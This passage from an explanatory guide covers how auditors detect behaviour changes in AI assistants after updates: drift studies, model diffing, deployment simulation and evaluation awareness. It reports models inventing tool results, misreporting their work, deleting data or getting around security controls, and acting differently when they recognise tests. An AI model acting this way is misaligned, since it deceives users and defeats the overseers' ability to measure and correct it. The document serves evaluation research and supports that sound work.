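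With reasoning switched on, Qwen's answers varied little, and the self-interest battery had an 80% chance of detecting a drift of about three points. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning switched off, a drift had to reach about 6.5 to 11 points to have the same chance of being detected. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

The table shows, in percentage points, how far each trained copy's rate of acceptable answers on the self-interest battery was below that of the copy trained on correct advice.

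| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until nine tenths of its training answers were harmful. For the copy trained on 75% harmful advice, Kaplan estimated that any drift in self-interest was probably smaller than three points. But with reasoning off, the same copy gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first. Kaplan's estimate was correct for the model with reasoning on, but it would have badly misled an auditor whose client used the model with reasoning off.

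A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run with the 75% copy, 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to five. Less than 2% of replies combined harmful reasoning with an acceptable answer, so the model did not seem to be concealing harmful plans. Kaplan suggests that the medical training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. He has not tested either explanation directly. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an auditor has good reason to test the model both with and without it.

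A single overall score would also have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the copy trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall, well within the noise, even though its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points.

Kaplan also measured how far the models' activations had moved in directions associated with particular traits. In the Qwen copy trained on 75% harmful advice, the power-seeking measure made 71% of the shift that fully harmful training produced. But training on correct advice alone had also moved this measure, and harmful advice then added only about half as much again. The measure was good at detecting that training had changed the model, but it did not reliably show whether the change was harmful.

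### How far the drift study applies

Kaplan did not test closed models or updates made by a provider. His two models are small, he used training data on only two topics, and he trained just one copy for most doses, so the jump at 90% might occur at a different point in another model or training run. The questions also look like tests, and he did not study models that hide a change on purpose. His results show that reasoning can hide drift, but not how often it does so in the large models that most people use.

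He argues that the scorer does not need to be more capable than the model, because its biases cancel out if it judges both versions the same way. That is true when nothing has changed, but a constant bias can still make a real change look smaller. His scorer for medical advice recognised only 77% of known harmful answers. If it missed the same share for both versions, a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% would look like 7.7% to 15.4%. The scorer could also miss a change completely if the new version expressed the same bad advice more subtly.

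Most auditors can't retrain the airline's assistant to introduce changes of known size, but they can replace 5% of its stored replies with ones that wrongly promise refunds and check whether their comparison detects the difference. This tests the scorer and the statistics, but not whether the questions would reveal a real change in the assistant.

### Finding changes that nobody listed

If the airline's new assistant has begun to recommend particular hotels, a battery about refunds will miss it. Model diffing searches for systematic differences between two models without a list of what to look for. One approach uses a language model to describe the differences, and Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, carried it out as follows:

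1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
3. A program groups similar differences.
4. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".

The other approach they tested uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as table formatting. The researchers passed both models' answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder attached. They counted how often each feature was active in each model's answers, selected the features with the largest differences, and had a language model describe them. Because the autoencoder is attached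 to the reader, this approach, like the first, doesn't need access to the internals of the models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each one, an AI judge decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one model's answer, in the other's, or in neither. They calculated two figures:

frequency = prompts where the judge chose either model / all prompts

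accuracy = prompts where the judge chose the predicted model / prompts where it chose either

Combining frequency and accuracy into one score could hide important differences. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. If an auditor subtracted wrong verdicts from right ones, the hypothesis would score 3.4%. A difference in tone would get the same score if the judge noticed it on every prompt but attributed it to the right model only 51.7% of the time.

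### What the two approaches found

The approaches performed similarly overall but revealed different things. Both revealed the harmful advice. Only the AI-written descriptions showed that the average length of the model's answers had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. The sparse autoencoder revealed details of the financial advice, such as a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies.

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer one. Both approaches found differences Google had not documented. In the AI-written description, the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the sparse autoencoder picked out the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview. An auditor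 can more easily turn the plain description into a prediction, though the symbols are easier to count.

Both approaches failed on a version of Google's Gemma that researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. The approaches showed that its answers were shorter and sometimes broke off, but this was only a side effect of the training. The model never stated its assumption in its answers to those prompts, few of which made the user's gender relevant. An auditor who suspects such a trait needs prompts that could bring it out, such as requests for advice about clothes.

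Having a judge confirm a hypothesis on new prompts gives some protection against chance findings, but Kempf and colleagues warn that AI judges can be unreliable and that nobody knows how many real differences the approaches missed. They do not think the methods have been tested enough to serve as an audit on their own. An auditor could borrow Kaplan's null test and run the whole procedure on two sets of answers from the same version. If this produces as many convincing hypotheses as the comparison between versions, the auditor should distrust both lists.

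### Comparing models from the inside

An auditor with white-box access can compare the models' activations directly, using a crosscoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once. Researchers run both models on the same text and train the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations from one dictionary of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each model, and a longer vector means that the feature contributes more to that model's activations. Researchers can therefore estimate whether a feature belongs to model A, to model B or to both:

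share for model A = length of A's vector / (length of A's vector + length of B's vector)

A value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to A, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. But a crosscoder tends to learn shared features before the differences an auditor wants to find, because a feature that helps rebuild both models reduces the total error more than a feature that helps with only one.

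Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and preventing those features from helping to rebuild the other. In artificial data with known differences, this "dedicated feature crosscoder" found more of those differences than a standard one, but it also generally produced more false alarms.

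Earlier published work had used crosscoders only to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied them to models with different architectures, which matters because a new release may not share its predecessor's design. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. When they strengthened the Llama feature, Llama made such claims more strongly. Transferring the feature to Qwen had almost no effect.

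The researchers had suspected these political differences from earlier work, but they had not expected to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, while weakening it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it usually made them up. This finding is the best evidence in the study that crosscoders can discover differences nobody was looking for.

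Most of the features that seemed to belong to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on chance and settings. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, the one for American superiority in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using crosscoders to find possible differences, then checking each one by changing the feature and testing the model's behaviour.

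A feature that exists in only one model also doesn't show that the other lacks the concept. Llama may represent the Communist Party's positions in another way. And in preliminary experiments, the researchers had difficulty separating a base model's features from those of a further-trained version. That is a serious drawback for auditors, since many updates are further-trained versions of the same model.

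### What to test again after an update

An auditor who saves time by re-testing only the questions on which the old version had low confidence may miss new failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six updates in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and finds that the old version's low confidence only partly predicts which of its correct answers will become wrong. In one such change, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one named the howler monkey. Low confidence is a weaker predictor on harder tasks, and other warning signs worked for only some kinds of task.

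The auditor should therefore include a random sample of old successes, even ones that seemed safe. If all 300 in a sample succeed again, compatibility is at least 99%, at 95% confidence. If the auditor sends the 400 original messages to the airline's new assistant and again finds no forbidden refund, the new assistant's true rate of forbidden refunds could still be as high as 0.75%. Adding the 400 old answers would halve that figure only if both versions have the same rate, and the auditor is still trying to find out whether they do.

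After the random sample, the auditor should test the behaviours where a wrong prediction would do the most harm, and report the results for each separately. For the airline, these might be refunds, disclosure of other passengers' bookings, and advice about missed connections. The auditor should run these tests in the chat window that customers use, with the same instructions and reasoning setting that the airline uses. If the old assistant gave in to distressed customers but not to calm ones, the auditor should send the new one both kinds of message, since it may now give in to everybody.

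Some knowledge doesn't depend on the version. An update doesn't change the airline's refund rules or, at first, the share of customers who write in Polish or lose their temper. The auditor can reuse the test messages and scoring instructions, and keep old rules about the system's behaviour as hypotheses. The old failure rate can serve as a first estimate, with the same caution as the hotel assistant's failure rate.

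Much of this work has to happen before the update, because the old version may no longer be available afterwards. The auditor should run the full set of questions on the old version twice, as a null test of how much replies vary without an update, and save every reply with the date, model name and settings. Kaplan kept all the replies he collected, so he could later score them again with a different AI judge. Running a smaller set of questions every week under the same model name can reveal an unannounced update.

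## How well do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

An auditor who has compared two versions of the airline's assistant still doesn't know how many forbidden refunds the new one will promise next month. That number depends on what customers write as well as how the assistant replies, and most tests before release don't resemble real customer messages.

### Why difficult tests say little about frequency

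People who write safety tests choose inputs that are likely to cause failures, because ordinary questions reveal little about how an assistant behaves under pressure. OpenAI, for example, uses "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which its earlier models did badly. Failure rates on such prompts can be much higher than in ordinary use. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 gave disallowed replies to 17.8% of the challenging prompts about harassment. On a broadly representative sample of conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower.

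The higher figure is useful to a developer who wants to reduce harassment, but an auditor who multiplied it by the number of conversations would get a forecast that is far too high.

Difficult tests can also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose two versions of the airline's assistant each fail at random on 10% of 1,000 difficult messages, and the auditor keeps only the 100 messages that the old version failed. The new version will fail about ten of these, so it will look ten times better although it is no better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about attack prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which naturally do worse on them.

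### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor instead draws n messages at random from real use, and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a test finds no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 15,000 of the airline's five million conversations. With no failures in 100,000 trials, the limit is 0.003%, or 150 conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same calculation in reverse to show that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%.

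The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the auditor drew them at random from the use in question. Fifty messages in 20 wordings each are not 1,000 independent trials, and a sample from January may not represent July, when more families travel. The rule also assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. An assistant that withstands 1,000 attacks has shown a low failure rate for attacks of that kind. It will probably do at least as well with ordinary customers, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

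### Replaying real conversations

A developer that is about to replace a model already has a large sample of real use, namely the old model's conversations. In deployment simulation, the developer replays these conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in five steps:

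1. They picked users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
2. The new model wrote the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. The researchers added any new kinds to their list, fixed the grading instructions for each kind, and had a language model grade the replies. The share of bad replies was the forecast.
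5. After release, they graded the new model's real replies in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing search results.

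The same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the forecasts predict the grader's scores. If the grader misses a subtle kind of lie both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though those lies were never counted.

The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

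### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tried to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They could compare simulation with the challenging prompts on 27 changes, covering nine categories over three updates. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so for seven (54%).

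An auditor doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 changes, simulation predicted 20 correctly and the challenging prompts predicted 16, which is a smaller gap. Among the larger changes, the challenging prompts gave six wrong predictions, three of them about extremism. No version had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

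In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast rate differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be either 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios.

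That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's replies, the actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulated forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

### Forecasting from the previous version's rate

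Repeating the old rates is the natural baseline, since it takes no extra work once the developer has measured them. Simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how unlikely the actual outcomes were under a forecast, so large errors on common behaviours affect it most. The table shows five categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

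| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Produces harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| States as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate alone. But the real rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times the forecast. An auditor who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected this behaviour to almost disappear, but it tripled.

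Simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The old rate is hard to improve on when little changes, but an auditor who relies on it will miss every large change.

Correcting a copying mistake also changed the overall result. Williams and colleagues had entered GPT-5.2's rate for the fourth behaviour in the table as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast. This gave simulation the better average score, though not by a statistically significant margin. They corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes and reported the new result, which was less favourable to simulation. They also fixed an error that had weakened the forecasts from the challenging prompts. Simulation still beat those forecasts in six of nine categories, but the researchers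 do not treat this as confirmation because they also made this correction after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more careful way to forecast change. OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations, so faults that affect both equally cancel out. An auditor could multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, the method gives 8.0, which is further from the real rate of 11.4 than the original forecast of 12.0. The method needs testing on more releases before auditors rely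 on it.

### Where the errors came from

A simulated forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected them. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Here the conversations were right by design, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the environment or from chance. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, in which the same model had continued GPT-5.2's conversations. The two errors multiply:

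forecast / real rate = (own replay / real rate) × (forecast / own replay)

Suppose the airline's test environment makes forbidden refunds half as common as they really are, and the old conversations include too many distressed customers, which makes these refunds 1.5 times as common. The forecast will be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the real rate. It looks fairly accurate only because the two errors partly cancel, so fixing only one could make the forecast worse.

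For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the environment caused these errors mainly because they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed that software. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the typical error from the environment was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

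These improvements changed OpenAI's simulation so much that the company could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. A developer that keeps improving its method could avoid this by also running the old method once more, so that it can compare at least one set of published forecasts with the outcomes.

### Rates change while the version stays the same

Misbehaviour rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates under the earlier GPT-5 models and found that, for a typical category, rates varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. The difference between models was greater only among the largest changes.

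The airline's assistant could show the same pattern. A week of storms and cancelled flights would bring more angry customers, and the rate of forbidden refunds could rise sharply with no update. If the airline happened to install a new version that week, an auditor who compared the rates before and after would blame the update.

Part of the variation in ChatGPT may have come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions and other settings during these periods. The researchers could not separate the effects of these changes from the effects of changes in what users wrote. An auditor who wants to know what an update did should give both versions the same conversations. To forecast next month's rate, the auditor should probably use the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer period and later concluded that recent data might have worked better.

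### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The third step of the method is a search for new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they retrospectively ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

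For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. By the rule of three, a sample of that size could support a limit of about 0.0004%. The researchers chose a higher limit because they assumed the audit needs at least ten examples to notice a new behaviour, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. Their limit still depends on the audit finding every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

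### Do replayed conversations look like tests?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so Williams and colleagues measured how much their simulated conversations looked like tests. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests.

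The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the test transcripts. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

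In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but before a release the new model has to continue another model's. The experiment doesn't rule out that the new model could notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside auditors usually can't see users' private conversations with a developer's models, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

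Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor normally can't read private conversations or a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

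Sheahan and Carroll, who also co-wrote the main study, examined five models and found a serious weakness behind these averages. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have completed work, than in the others. This is probably because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contained at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Public conversations can therefore support a rough forecast about ordinary chat, but not about an assistant that changes bookings.

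An outside auditor can also use WildChat to compare developers, who can't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its conversations on 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models already had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour. The two methods gave the same ranking for 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models.

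The agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also leads to serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as inventing facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. They had no private data from the other developers, so they could not check whether the WildChat rates matched real use of those models.

### What replayed conversations leave out

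The study used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, company accounts and access through the API. If the airline's assistant runs through the API, the study's rates don't describe the airline's customers. The simulations may also leave out filters and other layers around the model, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in the real product than its GPT-5.5 simulation suggested.

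New uses are missing because the old system did not support them. If the airline's new assistant can rebook flights and the old one could not, the old conversations contain few requests to rebook, but customers will start making them as soon as they learn it is possible. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method works when a model gains abilities in a jump like this.

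The method also tests one reply at a time. If the new assistant is more generous than the old one in its first reply, a customer may ask for more in the next message, and the replay won't capture that. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though the researchers give no details.

Rare events are even harder to predict. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately replaying more of the risky conversations, then correcting the results for their overrepresentation in the sample.

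Suppose 1% of the airline's customers are distressed. The auditor replays 500 messages from distressed customers and 500 from others. Ten of the replies to distressed customers (2%) contain a forbidden promise, and none of the other replies do. Weighting each rate by its share of customers gives 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.02%. But by the rule of three, the rate among the other customers could be as high as 0.6%, about 30 times the overall estimate. Extra tests of distressed customers make the estimate more precise only if most of the failures occur among them.

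### Long tasks with tools

A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the researchers wanted to forecast, so they had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

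The imitation was poor until the researchers gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

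A judge that can't tell simulated use from real use may still miss differences that affect behaviour, so comparing results with real use is more informative. When OpenAI simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model took serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data or getting around security controls, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of the staff's real use showed increases of similar size. This is good evidence that the method can work for agents, although some of the tasks replayed in the simulation came from use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on use of the older model.

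OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 such tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's staff are unusual users, and the company cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

### Simulated customers

A company with few or no suitable conversations can simulate the customers too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for an assistant that handles card deliveries. Language models play the customers and imitate the bank's tools, so a conversation can run for several messages without touching a real account.

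The researchers compared 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each of four versions the bank had used. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions. A simpler simulator, which used much the same information but no detailed plan for each customer, ranked the best version last.

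The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, who used 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of conversations, compared with 22% for simulated customers. For the worst version, the simulated failure score was 0.56 and the real one 0.44. The bank therefore uses simulation to choose which versions to try with real customers, and relies on the trial for the final measurement. The method doesn't test the bank's own computer systems, so a version could pass and still fail when it tries to send a card. Employees of Nubank and of the company that sells the simulator wrote the study.

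### Doubts from outside the developers

OpenAI's researchers likewise studied their own company's method. They registered their forecasts publicly and reported unfavourable results, including the failure to beat the old rates. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment, because the conversations are private.

Independent researchers are more doubtful about such forecasts in general. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. Replaying real conversations partly answers Mallen's objection for ordinary chat, because the test setting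 is then close to the real one. Reuel's objection applies fully to agents, for which there is much less evidence.

Both kinds of test also take more time than outside evaluators usually have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often needed. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce nevertheless told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence available about the safety of companies' models.

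The airline's auditor is better placed than most outsiders because the airline has its own records. The auditor can replay last month's conversations with both the old and the new assistant, using simulated booking tools, and write down a forecast for each kind of failure next to the old assistant's real rate. Two weeks after the update, a colleague who hasn't seen the forecasts can grade a random sample of real replies. If the old rates are closer to the results than the forecasts are, the auditor should find out whether the test environment or the customers' messages caused the error before using the simulation for the next update.

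## What if the system behaves differently because it recognises a test?

Auditors who make a forecast from test conversations assume that the airline's assistant would have replied the same way to a real customer. This may be wrong if the assistant detects signs of a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness". The term describes how a model responds to its input and doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

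### How recognition distorts an estimate

Suppose the assistant promises a forbidden refund in 5% of the difficult conversations it takes for real, and in none of those it takes for tests. The auditor runs 1,000 difficult test conversations, and the assistant recognises 800 of them. It makes ten forbidden promises, all in the other 200. The auditor therefore measures a rate of 1%, a fifth of the rate in conversations the assistant takes for real. In general, if r is the share of tests that the system recognises,

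measured rate = r × (failure rate in recognised tests) + (1 − r) × (failure rate in unrecognised tests)

which here gives 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%.

If the auditor could see which tests the assistant had recognised, they could leave those out and get a failure rate of 10/200, or 5%. This figure might still need adjusting, because the unrecognised tests may be milder than the others and the assistant may mistake some real customers for testers. If it made that mistake in 10% of difficult conversations, its real failure rate in them would be 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%.

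Usually the auditor sees only the recognition that the model puts into words. If the assistant mentions a test in 160 of the 800 conversations, leaving those out gives 10/840, or 1.2%, which is hardly better than the original estimate. An auditor who assumes that the system never fails a test it recognises can instead divide the measured rate by 1 − r, but the answer depends heavily on r:

| Assumed share of tests recognised | Estimated failure rate in unrecognised conversations |
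|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |

A perfect result is also weaker evidence if the assistant recognised some of the tests. If it passes all 1,000 tests but recognised 800, only the other 200 are evidence of how it behaves in conversations it believes are real. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in those conversations rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### When a system behaves worse in tests

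Tests can also overstate how often a system misbehaves. An assistant that detects fake booking records might delete them without asking, although it would be careful with real ones. Suppose it does this in 5% of the tests it recognises and 1% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 4.2%, more than four times the rate in conversations the assistant believes are real.

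*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments that strengthened or weakened internal signals of test awareness in several open models. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. One possible reason for greater compliance, according to the paper, is that real consequences seem absent.

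The direction of the change may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that they were testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. This reasoning may not have caused the difference, but an auditor who counts both kinds of reasoning together will miss the difference.

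### Recognising, mentioning and acting

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. The airline's assistant might recognise that a customer is invented and apply the refund rules more strictly, without mentioning the test. It might also write "this could be a test" in its reasoning and still give the same reply. Auditors usually measure recognition by asking the model, and count mentions by searching its reasoning and replies. To measure the effect on behaviour, they have to change the model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

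In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one. A transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

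The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors, reaching 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.87 for Google and 0.83 for OpenAI. An auditor can't use these scores as r in the formula above, because an AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that the model recognises 89% of tests.

The wording of the question strongly affects whether a model identifies a test. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never did so when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the conversation's origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. A fixed set of questions from earlier research had lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

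The choice of real conversations matters too. All the models that Li and colleagues compared judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even when the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages. This is a problem for deployment simulation, because the older model's style may affect how real the replayed conversations seem.

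Asking about tests can also make a model more suspicious. This changes the AUROC only if it changes the order of the scores, for example by casting more doubt on some real conversations than on obvious tests. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, but this is reasonable only if the model answers honestly, and the auditor can't be sure that it does.

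### Cues from the task and from the environment

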